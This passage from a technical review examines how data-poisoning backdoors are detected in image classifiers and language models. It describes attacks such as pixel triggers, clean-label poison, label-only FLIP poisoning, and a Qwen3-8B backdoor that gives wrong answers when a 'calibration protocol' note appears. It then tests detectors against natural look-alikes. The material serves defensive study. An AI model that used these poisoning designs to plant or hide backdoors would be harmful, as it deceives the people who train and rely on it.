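2. Make the swap between a member and a non-member that most increases the sum, and repeat until no swap helps.
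3. Do this 1,000 times for each of ten sizes, which double from 10 to 5,120.
4. Add 1/k to an example's score each time it ends up in a final group of size k.
5. Remove the highest-scoring tenth of the training set and train a new model.

### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9, a small image network, training 100,000 networks for each of eight attacks. The triggers were a black pixel, a black 3×3 square, and a three-part pattern whose parts appeared one at a time in training and together in testing. Four attacks used dirty-label poison and four used clean-label poison. Two of the clean-label attacks also perturbed the images to make them harder to recognize. The clean-label poisoning percentages are probably shares of the target class, since 10% of CIFAR-10 would be the entire class.

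The table gives two AUROCs for each attack as percentages. The first measures how reliably poisoned training examples respond more strongly to the trigger than clean ones, with responses calculated using the true list of poisoned images. The second evaluates the greedy search score, which doesn't use the list.

| Setting | Attack | Poison | Response to trigger | Search score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
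| 1 | Dirty-label | 1.5% | 99.9 | 94.3 |
| 2 | Dirty-label | 5% | 60.9, then 99.3 | 92.3 |
| 3 | Dirty-label | 1.5% | 98.0 | 74.4 |
| 4 | Dirty-label | 5% | 97.7 | 80.2 |
| 5 | Clean-label, perturbed | 1.5% | 99.9 | 93.4 |
| 6 | Clean-label, perturbed | 5% | 99.9 | 93.2 |
| 7 | Clean-label, plain | 5% | 97.0 | 91.1 |
| 8 | Clean-label, plain | 10% | 98.3 | 95.5 |

Detection initially failed in Setting 2 because the attack was too effective. A random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the networks to learn the trigger so thoroughly that one more made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was essentially zero. Khaddaj and colleagues then reduced the subsets from 50% of the data to 30%, so each contained about 750 poisoned images. At that number, adding more still increased the trigger's effect, and the AUROC rose from 60.9 to 99.3. Gradient-based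 influence estimates have a similar weakness, since they give low scores to examples the model has already learned.

A real defender would have had trouble making this correction, because Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed the problem by plotting the strength of a trigger they had planted. Knowing the amount of poison wouldn't have been enough to identify the problem either, since setting 4 also had 5% and worked with the larger subsets. Without knowing the trigger, a defender would have to repeat the whole procedure at several subset sizes, training new networks for each. Khaddaj and colleagues also removed 20% of the data instead of 10% in setting 2 because they knew it contained more poison.

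They take the high AUROCs in the first column as evidence that the trigger is the strongest feature. These figures directly show that poisoned examples respond to the trigger and clean ones mostly don't, but they don't compare the trigger with other features of the same size. The search score is a better test of the trigger's relative strength because every other group in the data competes with the poison. It is lower than the first-column AUROC in every setting once setting 2 has been corrected. In setting 3, a clean image outranks a poisoned one in about a quarter of all pairs. Natural features may be competing successfully there, or the greedy search may be missing the best block.

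Khaddaj and colleagues assumed that backdoor attacks correspond to the strongest feature and checked this only on data they had poisoned themselves, but later work has sometimes treated it as established. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), which proposes a way to train a clean model on poisoned data without trusted examples, cites them as having validated it.

The method disabled the attacks very well. The next table gives the attack success rate, in percent, after applying each defense and retraining the model. The inverse self-paced learning defense is based on the assumption that poison doesn't help a model classify clean examples. SPECTRE has no results for settings 2 and 4.

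| Setting | No defense | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Inverse self-paced learning | Datamodel search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9 | 88.3 | 73.8 | 87.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 96.4 | 96.3 | 95.4 | – | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 50.5 | 51.3 | 10.4 | 55.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 95.9 | – | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 15.7 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 7.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 58.6 | 45.4 | 0.7 | 46.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
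| 7 | 26.1 | 23.6 | 9.2 | 18.5 | 9.9 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 50.6 | 44.8 | 24.7 | 44.1 | 26.1 | 3.4 |

The datamodel search cut every attack's success rate to 3.6% or less, but inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in the first six settings. It also lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean test images in each setting, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points for the datamodel search. The datamodel search was clearly better only against plain clean-label poison, which violates inverse self-paced learning's assumption that poison does not help a model with clean examples.

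The older methods did poorly, but the table is better evidence about these eight settings than about those methods in general. Spectral signatures left the attack in setting 1 with a 74% success rate, whereas Tran and colleagues had used the method to bring all 16 of their main attacks close to the rate of a clean network. Khaddaj and colleagues wrote their own implementation and used a different network, and either difference could account for some of the gap.

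### Strong features that nobody planted

The success rates show that the method removes enough poison to disable an attack, but not that the removed images are poisoned. Most of them must be clean. Setting 1 had 750 poisoned images and the defense removed 5,000, so at least 4,250 of the removed images, or 85%, were clean. If the percentage in setting 5 refers to the target class, that attack used only 75 images, and at least 98.5% of the removed images were clean.

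As with spectral signatures, such a list is not evidence against a contributor. A better search wouldn't change that, because feature strength doesn't depend on how a feature got into the data. In the wildlife example, the stamp in the relabelling attacker's photographs should be a very strong feature, since nothing else in them predicts "deer". It would be just as strong if the same photographs came from the volunteer's misfiled memory card.

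The trail camera's score would depend on whether the rest of the training set has similar pictures. If its pictures show deer in daylight, the network can learn to recognize them from the thousands of other deer pictures, so each one makes little difference. If they are the only pictures of deer at night, each one helps the network recognize the others, as with the rare dog breed. The method would then flag the clean photographs whose removal would hurt the model most. They might even rank above the stamped-deer attacker's photographs if that attacker had used ordinary daytime deer.

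The search returns a result even when the data contains no poison, because every table of weights has a block with the largest sum. The defense removes a tenth of the data whether or not any of it is poisoned. All eight settings Khaddaj and colleagues tested contained poison, so their results don't give a false positive rate for a clean dataset.

The datamodels that Ilyas and colleagues fitted to unpoisoned CIFAR-10 suggest that the greedy search would pick out images that look alike. The largest weights linked such images, including near-duplicates. When they clustered images by their datamodels, the clusters seemed to correspond to subpopulations that shared distinctive visual features. Near-duplicates would probably score especially high in the search, because its scoring favors small, tight groups. An appearance in a final group of 10 adds 0.1 to an example's score, while one in a group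 of 5,120 adds about 0.0002.

Running the search on clean data would take little new computation, since Ilyas and colleagues have published their datamodels for CIFAR-10. If the strongest groups in clean data were much weaker than planted triggers, a defender could set a cutoff and leave alone any dataset whose strongest group fell below it. If their strengths overlapped, the defender could use strength only to decide which groups to inspect first.

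*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) applies related tools where there is no attacker. It finds training examples that disproportionately affect a classifier's performance on groups it handles badly, and removes a small number of them. A high score suggests only that removing an example would help, regardless of the example's origin.

### Computing cost and cheaper substitutes

Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks for each setting, at about 40 seconds per network. They ran three at once on each of 16 graphics processors, so one setting took about a day. That is practical for CIFAR-10, but if a single training run took a day, 100,000 runs in sequence would take 274 years. Smaller subsets can require more networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 on halves of CIFAR-10 and 1.5 million on tenths of it.

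TRAK is the obvious substitute for datamodels. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) report that it can match datamodels on the linear datamodeling score (LDS) with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs when networks train on random subsets of the data. In a blog post about their paper, Khaddaj and colleagues suggest that TRAK could replace datamodels in their search, but their experiments on the eight attacks used datamodels.

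A good LDS doesn't guarantee that the substitution would work. Each random subset contains nearly the same share of a trigger's carriers, so a method can predict the subsets' effects well overall while getting the weights among the carriers wrong. TRAK also did badly in the patch-trigger test by Tailor and colleagues, but that test started from individual bad predictions, so TRAK might perform differently in a search for groups.

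Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) calculates influence exactly for one particular network by differentiating a prediction backward through the entire training run. This requires a forward and a backward pass through training for each prediction studied. The search for the strongest feature needs scores for all 50,000 training examples, so it would require 50,000 such passes. Each takes about as much computation as a training run, so the method would save little compared with training 100,000 networks.

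*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by measuring a weighted mixture of many predictions in each one. A well-chosen set of mixtures can approximate the whole table of influences. For 500 CIFAR-10 test images and 100 passes, the method for predicting the effects of removals had an LDS of 0.45, compared with 0.91 for the exact calculation. A second method, designed to reproduce the table itself, had a relative error of 0.16 and seems better suited to the search, which depends on the table's largest entries. Accuracy falls as the number of images grows, and Chen and colleagues tested at most 1,000 images, not 50,000. They did not test either method on poisoned data.

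Exact influence would probably also miss the attack in setting 2. It measures the effect of a tiny change to the full training set, which contains all 2,500 poisoned images, and adding another poisoned image had already stopped making a difference at about 1,250. A defender using datamodels can shrink the subsets, but one using exact influence would have to repeat the calculation on smaller training sets to get the same benefit.

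Another way to save computation is to study a smaller model. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compares models with 57 million and 760 million parameters trained on the same range of datasets. Their losses generally rose and fell together, although the small models used 175 times less computation. A defender might therefore fit datamodels to a small model and apply the results to a large one. But the comparison varied the whole training distribution, while a trigger may depend on only a few hundred examples. A small model might also need more of those examples than a large one before it learns the trigger.

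## Experiments that place harmless look-alikes beside the poison

In most of the experiments so far, finding the trigger was enough to find the poison. The main exceptions used cover images, which have the trigger but keep their correct labels. A few other studies put poison in the same training set as harmless examples that a method might mistake for it. These studies are the most direct evidence on whether attribution can tell the two apart.

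### Classes with several subgroups

Activation clustering always splits a class in two, so if a class already contains several kinds of picture, it might separate one kind from another and leave the poison mixed in. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2018 by merging handwritten sevens, eights and nines into one class, "7+", and poisoning it with other digits that had the trigger. They also poisoned the warning signs in their traffic data, a class that includes signs for pedestrian crossings, merging lanes, road dips and traffic lights.

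The table gives the accuracy of the split and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100% only if both do.

| Poison taken from | Labelled as | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixes | 7+ | 99.93% | 99.78% |
| Fours, fives and sixes | 7+ | 99.9% | 99.68% |
| Stop and speed limit signs | Warning | 100% | 100% |

Chen and colleagues think the method did not pick out the natural subgroups because the network was trained to separate sixes from the 7+ class, but not to tell sevens, eights and nines apart. A plot of the activations fits this explanation. The poison lies close to clean digits from its source classes, while the sevens, eights and nines are much less distinct from one another.

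By the same reasoning, a seven with the trigger and the label "7+" might not stand out either. Chen and colleagues didn't test such clean-label poison. Their experiment shows that clustering can separate mislabeled examples from a varied set of correctly labeled ones, but not whether it can separate planted examples from natural ones when both are labeled correctly.

The natural subgroups also differed from the trail camera's photographs in that each digit made up about a third of its merged class and none had a mark that the others lacked.

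Even with a near-perfect split, the defender has to decide whether either cluster is poison, and the varied classes made this harder. The warning signs had a silhouette score of 0.09 both with and without poison. Cluster size did not help either, since the smaller cluster held 29% of the poisoned warning class and 30% of the clean 7+ class. Only exclusionary reclassification, which checks a cluster's labels against a model trained without that cluster, clearly separated poisoned from clean data. The poisoned warning cluster scored 0 and the clean one 5.83, on opposite sides of the suggested cutoff of 1.

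### The same trigger in two contexts

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), Li and colleagues put the trigger itself in the harmless examples. They again fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions with explanations. Every prompt began by naming either a "Review Set" or a "Practice Set", and 1,000 of the prompts ended with the trigger, a note that a "calibration protocol" was active.

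| Context | Trigger | Final answer | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Set | Yes | Wrong | 500 |
| Practice Set | Yes | Right | 500 |
| Review Set | No | Right | 2,000 |
| Practice Set | No | Right | 2,000 |

Neither the context nor the trigger alone identifies the poison, because each also appears in harmless examples. The names of the sets and protocols vary, with examples such as Alpha and Kappa, so the model can't rely on one fixed string. The poisoned responses also keep the correct explanation. For example, one explains that a mug is not a living thing but still gives the mug as the answer for which item is living.

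The model learned the rule fairly well. It gave the attacker's answer to 80.9% of new Review Set questions with the trigger, and it answered about 94% of questions correctly when either the trigger or the Review Set context was missing.

Each attribution method then ranked the 5,000 training examples by their contribution to the wrong answers. The next table shows how many of the 500 poisoned and 500 harmless triggered examples reached the top 500, averaged over three training runs.

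| Method | Behavior measured | AUPRC | Poisoned | Harmless with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Answer logit | 0.872 | 422 | under 1 |
| TracIn | Answer margin | 0.782 | 374 | 1 |
| TracIn | Loss on the whole response | 0.481 | 252 | 15 |
| TracIn | Loss on the explanation | 0.104 | 57 | 59 |
| Representation similarity | – | 0.492 | 244 | 106 |
| Random choice | – | 0.105 | 53 | 51 |

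With the answer logit, TracIn had a false positive rate of 0.001 on the harmless triggered examples. Representation similarity had a rate of 0.212, about twice the 0.102 for random choice.

The choice of which behavior to measure matters so much because the poisoned and harmless responses both have correct explanations and differ only in whether the final answer is correct. The logit of the wrong answer isolates this difference. The loss on the whole response dilutes it, and the loss on the explanation leaves out the answer.

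Representation similarity does not use the training answers. A test question with the trigger resembles any training prompt with the trigger, so harmless prompts that contain it also rise in the ranking. The method still found many poisoned examples, presumably because "Review Set" is also part of the prompt. Its AUPRC varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.283.

An investigator also needs an input on which the trigger works and the wrong output it produces. When Li and colleagues used triggered questions but measured support for the correct answer, TracIn's AUPRC with the answer logit fell from 0.872 to 0.061. This is below chance, as expected, because the poison pushes the model away from the correct answer. When they measured support for the wrong answer on questions without the trigger, the AUPRC was 0.308.

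The other gradient methods still did badly with the answer logit: TRAK, LESS and a simple gradient comparison scored between 0.18 and 0.22. TracIn also uses checkpoints from before the model became confident, which may explain part of its lead, but not all of it, because LESS ignores gradient length and also scored poorly.

Li and colleagues then removed TracIn's top 500 examples and retrained the model. The attack success rate fell from 80.9% to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% from removing the 500 poisoned examples, and clean accuracy hardly changed. About 78 poisoned examples remained, too few to keep the backdoor working. When they removed the 500 harmless triggered examples instead, the rate was 81.1%. The harmless examples have the trigger but don't cause the behavior, so ranking them highly is an error in estimating influence as well as in detecting poison.

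They repeated the test on two other models and report the same overall trend. The results for Gemma-2-9B-it match it closely, with an AUPRC of 0.855 for TracIn with the answer logit and a false positive rate of 0.014 on the harmless triggered examples. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct match it only in part. Answer-based measures again beat the loss, but TracIn's AUPRC was 0.464, below the 0.626 of representation similarity. TracIn's false positive rate on the harmless triggered examples was 0.189, worse than random choice, though this figure varied a lot between runs. The backdoor was also weaker in Llama, with a success rate of 49.0%, so there was less behavior to trace.

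On two of the three models, attribution distinguished examples that caused a behavior from examples that merely had the same trigger. This is much stronger evidence than the perfect score on the "TY" trigger. Li and colleagues didn't test representation gradient tracing, which achieved that score, so it is unclear whether that method can make the same distinction.

The poisoned and harmless examples still differed in whether their answers were correct, so anyone with an answer key could have sorted them without a model. A publisher's faulty answer key for those 500 Review Set questions could have produced the same training file, and TracIn would then have given the same ranking. The researchers also planted both groups, so the test doesn't compare planted data with natural data.

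### Ordinary photographs with the wrong labels

Poison can be made from unaltered photographs, with an ordinary object as the trigger. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, did this with images from ImageNet and Open Images, a large collection whose annotations list every object in each picture. They counted how often each pair of objects appears together and looked for objects that accompany many others. Jeans, for example, often appear with guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and horses. To turn jeans into a trigger, the researchers took photographs showing jeans with any of these things and gave them all the same target label.

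On Open Images, the resulting models assigned 68% of test photographs with the trigger object to the target class, compared with 0% for models without the backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 79% to 72%, a larger drop than most pasted triggers cause.

Existing defenses did badly against these attacks. Activation clustering identified 9.7% of the poison. Spectral signatures identified 65.0%, but removing the flagged photographs and retraining reduced the attack's success by only 4%. Wenger and colleagues conclude that natural triggers resist defenses designed for digital ones.

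The amount of poison could also explain the poor results. In the main experiments, poison made up 20% of the training data. If ten classes share the clean 80% equally, each has 8%, and the target class also receives all the poison, which then makes up 20/28, or about 71%, of that class. Both methods assume that poison is the minority in its class, so they would tend to flag clean photographs. If the defense tests used the same mix, the poor results may have little to do with natural triggers. Even after spectral signatures caught 65% of the poison, the rest would still have equaled 7% of the original training data.

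The experiment also lacks harmless look-alikes, although the source collections contain many. Wenger and colleagues chose only photographs without the trigger object for the clean part of each training set. When the trigger was jeans, every training photograph with jeans was therefore poison, and a search of the object annotations would have found them all.

An attack called FLIP changes only labels and leaves the trigger out of the training data. The attacker first trains models on an ordinary backdoored dataset and records how their parameters change, then searches for wrong labels on clean images that would move a new model's parameters along the same path. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, changed 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels this way. The trained network classified 99.7% of truck images containing the trigger as deer.

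Searching for examples with the trigger is useless here, but the poisoned images still have wrong labels. Dey and Islam checked the labels by finding each image's 20 nearest neighbors and counting how many had a different label. Against an attack that turned dogs into cats, this check had an AUROC of only 0.546 with the poisoned network's own representations. The network had learned to place the mislabelled images among images with the same false label. With representations from DINOv2, a public image model that had never received these labels, the AUROC rose to 0.967. A control network trained on the correct labels gave 0.995.

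So the defender should look for wrong labels with a model that hasn't learned them. But as with exclusionary reclassification, accidental labeling errors would also fail this check, and clean-label poison could pass it.

Some wrong labels also look right because the two classes are similar. Dey and Islam used the similarity of DINOv2 features to estimate how many wrong labels an attacker could hide for each pair of classes. For trucks labelled as deer, the estimate was zero, and their best method, which compares each image with the average of each class, removed the attack. For three pairs of more similar classes, such as dogs and cats, about a quarter of the attack survived. Only one pair had an estimate of zero, so this is weak evidence that the estimate predicts how much of an attack will survive.

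Catching the poison also meant deleting many clean images. SPECTRE stopped the truck attack by deleting 20% of every class, or 10,000 images in total, of which at least 8,500 were clean. Dey and Islam's method deleted 6%, so at least half of the images it deleted were clean too.

### Poison aimed at one subgroup

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* reports experiments in which the training data contains both mislabelled poison and genuine members of the same natural subgroup. In the strongest CIFAR-10 result, fewer than 150 added images cut accuracy on one subgroup by about 74 percentage points. In the attacks on the five worst-hit subgroups, accuracy on images outside the targeted subgroup fell by only 1.3 points on average.

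The paper tested activation clustering and spectral signatures on a dataset of face photographs and one of film reviews. In the table, damage is the loss of accuracy on the attacked subgroup, in percentage points.

| Data | Method | Poison found | Training data removed | Damage before | Damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Faces | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
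| Film reviews | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| Film reviews | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

Activation clustering found all of the roughly 40 poisoned faces, but it removed about 1,800 of the 7,000 photographs to do so. The subgroup hardly recovered, which the paper attributes to the loss of so much other data. On film reviews, spectral signatures found slightly less poison than random removal would have. The subgroups are small, so chance may account for some of the changes in damage.

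The defense that discards high-loss examples gave mixed results on faces, even though it was given the exact number of poisoned examples to remove. In tests with two poisoned examples for every genuine member of the subgroup, it eliminated 48 points of damage in one subgroup but raised the damage in another from 24 to 26.

### Clean-label poison beside a small honest group

All the poison in the experiments above had wrong labels or answers. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) use poison with correct labels. They study methods that improve a model's accuracy on neglected groups and find that these methods can't distinguish such groups from poison.

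One dataset in these experiments, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training pictures of land birds and water birds. Most birds appear against the matching background, so models learn to rely on the background. This makes the smallest group, water birds on land, hard to classify. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model, selects the training pictures it gets wrong, and repeats them when training a second model. JTT isn't a poison detector, but some poison detectors also select examples that are hard to learn.

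The table shows the share of each group that JTT selected under three attacks.

| Attack | Poison | Water birds on land | Land birds on water | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label trigger | 98.5% | 94.6% | 36.9% | 5.0% |
| Mislabelled subgroup | 98.2% | 94.6% | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| Clean-label poison | 100% | 96.2% | 35.3% | 5.4% |

In the clean-label attack, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues made the poison by slightly altering pictures of water birds on land. The poisoned and unpoisoned pictures therefore had the same kind of content and the same label, and JTT selected nearly all of both. The gap between the selection rates, 100% and 96.2%, means little because the second had a standard deviation of 6.4 points over three runs. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, selection by loss can't distinguish poison from a legitimate minority.

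Learned representations did no better in the case Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested. The GEORGE method clusters the representations within each class and treats small clusters as neglected groups. With the dirty-label trigger, its smallest cluster held 98.5% of the poison and 93.4% of the water birds on land. When they used silhouette score to choose the number of clusters, GEORGE still put most of both groups in one small cluster.

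Mistaking poison for honest minority examples, or the reverse, does damage. The group methods repeated the poison along with the honest pictures, which strengthened the attacks and in one case raised the success rate from 0% to over 97%. A poisoning defense that removes examples with isolated gradients also removed honest minority examples, and in one case accuracy on the worst-served group fell from 55% to 41%. Combining the two kinds of method didn't help. Settings strict enough to stop the attack removed too many honest examples, and looser ones left poison for the group method to repeat.

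Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the stamped-deer attack and the trail camera, but it differs in two ways. Water birds on land are hard to learn because they contradict a shortcut, whereas the trail camera's photographs create a shortcut and may be easy to learn. The clean-label poison also had no shared trigger, because it was meant to change the predictions for five particular test images.

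### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares clean-label poison with a natural subset of equal size and strength. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* suggests that ideas from backdoor detection, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, could help with ordinary shortcuts. If they do, it will be because natural subsets leave traces similar to those of poison, which also makes the two hard to tell apart.

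The experiment could use the wildlife data, with an honest contributor supplying 250 deer photographs that carry one camera's time stamp. An attacker adds a different mark, such as a small logo, to 250 other deer photographs without changing the labels. The researchers then paste each mark onto pictures of other animals and measure how often the model labels them as deer. If it labels 40% of horses as deer with the stamp but only 20% with the logo, they adjust the marks until the rates match. Otherwise a method could separate the groups just by ranking the stronger shortcut first. In half of the runs they swap the marks, so that the appearance of a mark can't explain the result.

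The usual AUROC compares poison with all clean data, so 250 natural photographs among tens of thousands would barely change it. The researchers should calculate it on the two marked groups alone. A method could have an AUROC of 0.99 on the whole dataset and 0.5 on this comparison, which would mean that it finds marked photographs but can't distinguish the planted ones from the natural ones.

A result far from 0.5 would need a further test, because the method might be separating the photographs by scenery. The honest camera's photographs share a background and an angle, while the attacker's come from many places. The researchers could take the natural subset from many cameras of the same model, or have the attacker mark photographs from a single location. If the difference then disappeared, the method would have been detecting scenery, which an attacker can copy.

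## What the methods find in data nobody poisoned

Until someone runs that experiment, the closest substitute is to apply the methods to unpoisoned data, where every flagged example is a false positive. Few papers include this test. Spectral signatures and the datamodel search always fail it because they remove a fixed share of any training set.

### Clean classes that look poisoned

A defender using activation clustering can treat a class as clean if its silhouette score is low. Chen and colleagues suggested a cutoff between 0.10 and 0.15 because no clean class in their tests scored above 0.11. On their own data, a cutoff of 0.10 would flag three of the ten clean classes, and a cutoff of 0.15 would miss three of the ten poisoned ones.

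The cutoff doesn't carry over to other data. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) trained several kinds of network on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 and recorded the highest silhouette score among the ten classes.

| Clean data | Network | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, traffic signs and film reviews | Chen and colleagues' networks | 0.11 |
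| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Compact ResNet | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, six training runs | 0.35 to 0.51 |

The six wide networks had the same design and were trained on the same images, so the spread from 0.35 to 0.51 comes from chance in training. To avoid all false alarms with this network, Xiang and colleagues had to raise the cutoff to 0.52, and activation clustering then missed more than half of 18 attacks. When they specified which class to clean, the method removed between 79% and 99% of the poison, so its main problem was telling a poisoned class from a clean one.

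With smaller networks, the clustering often failed too. Poisoned and clean images lay close together, so the two clusters reflected natural variation within the class instead. In one attack on a DenseNet, the method removed a cluster containing 22% of the poisoned images and 49% of the clean images in the class. Spectral signatures had similar trouble. For one trigger on MobileNetV2, the 1,000 highest-scoring (most unusual) images in the poisoned class were almost all clean. They included 1% of the poisoned images, while a random 1,000 would have included about 18%.

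Chen and colleagues did not have this problem when they merged sevens, eights and nines into one class. Xiang and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the poison lies from the class. Natural variety does no harm when the poison is far away, but it dominates when the poison is close.

Their own method drops the fixed cutoff. For each pair of classes, it searches for a small pattern that moves nearly all images of the first class into the second. It reports an attack if one class is far easier to reach than the others. On 12 clean networks it raised one false alarm, which is consistent with its 5% significance level. Comparing classes within one network avoids retuning for each dataset, but a natural shortcut can also make one class unusually easy to reach. If the wildlife model relies heavily on the trail camera's stamp to recognize deer, and on no comparable mark for other animals,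 "deer" could stand out in this test.

### The same examples in different company

Another test shows which examples a filter removes from data with no poison. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for collections of captioned images. The filter ranks every example on six measures, such as whether similar images have similar captions and whether the caption contains a phrase that recurs in the collection. It then removes those that rank near the top on several measures. Over 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data.

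Li and colleagues then ran TraceGuard on clean examples from CC3M, a large set of captioned web images, and from the training and validation parts of COCO, a standard set of annotated photographs. It removed between 5% and 10% of each source when run on that source alone. They also built a mixture with equal numbers of examples from these three sources and from CIRR, another set that pairs images with text. TraceGuard removed 20% of the mixture, very unevenly.

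| Source within the mixture | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|
| CC3M | 41.4% |
| CIRR | 25.8% |
| COCO, training part | 7.1% |
| COCO, validation part | 5.7% |

The filter had removed 5.0% of CC3M when run on that dataset alone. CC3M's images and captions were the same in the mixture, but the filter now compared them with COCO's. Similarly, the trail camera's photographs may look odd in a class of daytime deer but ordinary in a class where every camera adds a stamp.

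TraceGuard can also remove examples from data that contains no poison. It chooses the size of its first set of suspects from a fixed list, and if no size clearly separates suspicious examples from the rest, it uses the smallest. The amount it removes is therefore weak evidence of whether the data is poisoned. When Li and colleagues poisoned CC3M data with the BadCLIP++ attack, TraceGuard removed 5% of the data, including all the poison. It also removed 5% of clean CC3M. In the poisoned data, about 94% of the removed examples must have been clean, because the attack used only about 0.3% of the data.

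Clean examples can look suspicious on several measures at once. In clean CC3M, TraceGuard removed 43% of the examples that ranked in the top tenth on at least three of the six measures. The COCO validation images showed the opposite pattern, so agreement between measures has no consistent meaning, even across clean datasets. Li and colleagues warn that a removal doesn't prove a contributor acted maliciously, and that unequal removal rates can change the make-up of the remaining data.

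### Why most alarms are false when poison is rare

Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms on a large dataset. Suppose it catches 95% of poisoned examples and flags 1% of clean ones, and a company runs it on a million examples of which 250 are poisoned:

- poisoned examples flagged: 0.95 × 250 ≈ 238
- clean examples flagged: 0.01 × 999,750 ≈ 9,998
- share of flags that are right: 238 / 10,236 ≈ 2.3%

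The odds that an example is poisoned start at about 1 to 4,000. A flag is strong evidence and multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.01, or 95, but that only raises them to about 1 to 42. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.024%, or one clean example in 4,200.

Running a second detector with the same rates would add nothing if it made exactly the same mistakes as the first. If the two detectors' mistakes were independent, both would flag about 226 poisoned and 100 clean examples, so 69% of the examples flagged by both would be poisoned. In practice the mistakes are likely to overlap, because a clean example that is unusual in one respect is often unusual in others.

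The calculation also treats all clean examples as equally likely to raise an alarm, and TraceGuard's results on the mixture show that this can be very wrong. A false positive rate of 1% on a million examples could mean 10,000 scattered oddities, or it could mean that the detector flagged all 10,000 photographs from a single unusual contributor and almost nothing else. In the second case, the investigator would find the same stamp, setting and label throughout the flagged files, which would look much more like an organized attack than scattered oddities would.

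### Triggers in normally trained models

The tests so far looked for suspicious training examples, but a defender can also search the finished model for patterns that act as triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* searched 56 models that other people had put online, all trained without known tampering: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two models that analyze software. It found 315 triggers, at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture moved 94% of the 50,000 validation images to the chosen class. In a film-review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

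The total of 315 should be interpreted with care because these triggers come from an optimization procedure that adjusts a pattern until it works, allowing changes as large as those in published attacks. One kind of trigger replaces half the picture with half of a picture from another class, so its success rate of almost 100% is unsurprising. The small patches, which succeeded 88% of the time on average across 20 CIFAR-10 networks, are better evidence of a real weakness. But an optimized pattern need not appear in any training photograph, so these triggers differ from a camera stamp that a person could point to.

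To find their cause, the paper optimized triggers to work on three CIFAR-10 networks of different designs at once, then tested them on other networks trained on the same data. Most succeeded more than 70% of the time. The weakest kind still worked on about half the test images for some networks, where chance would give 10%. Retraining a network with different settings weakened the triggers at most moderately. Smaller batches, for instance, lowered their success rate by about 20 percentage points. Because the networks shared the same training data, the paper names the composition of the dataset as the main cause.

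Transfer is good evidence of a common cause, but that cause may not be the networks' shared data, because they were also all image classifiers with similar building blocks. In a further test, triggers optimized on one family of designs generally worked better within that family than outside it. A more direct test would keep the design fixed, collect new pictures for the same ten classes, and check whether the triggers stop working.

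The larger problem for an investigator is that the paper attributes the triggers to "the dataset" without tracing any of them to particular training images. An influence method could rank the training images by their effect on the triggered predictions, but the ranking might not help. If the patch works because of a faint regularity in thousands of images, each will have a tiny score and there will be no group to inspect.

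Defenses designed for planted triggers mostly missed natural ones. The paper tested activation clustering on sets of validation images, some clean and some stamped with natural triggers. The silhouette scores of these mixed sets overlapped with those of purely clean sets, many of which scored higher. STRIP, a defense that blends an input with other pictures and flags it if the prediction barely changes, did little better. Against triggers that work on every class, it kept the share of missed inputs below 20% for only three of 20 models. The paper's explanation is that natural triggers use features the model already relies on for ordinary pictures, so its response to a triggered input does not look unusual.

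These tests used new inputs to a finished model, so they don't show that activation clustering would miss a natural subset in the training data. A trigger that these defenses miss isn't necessarily natural, since activation clustering also misses some planted triggers, such as those in the targeted attack on traffic signs.

### Tracing shortcuts on purpose

Other researchers use attribution to find shortcuts, so they hope to find a natural subset. Influence methods identify which training images matter for a prediction, but not which part of each image matters. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, add a step to locate that part. They first score each training image by the cosine similarity between its loss gradient and the test image's, as LESS does for text. They then differentiate this score with respect to the training image's pixels. A pixel gets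 a high value if changing it slightly would change the score a lot, and the values form a heat map.

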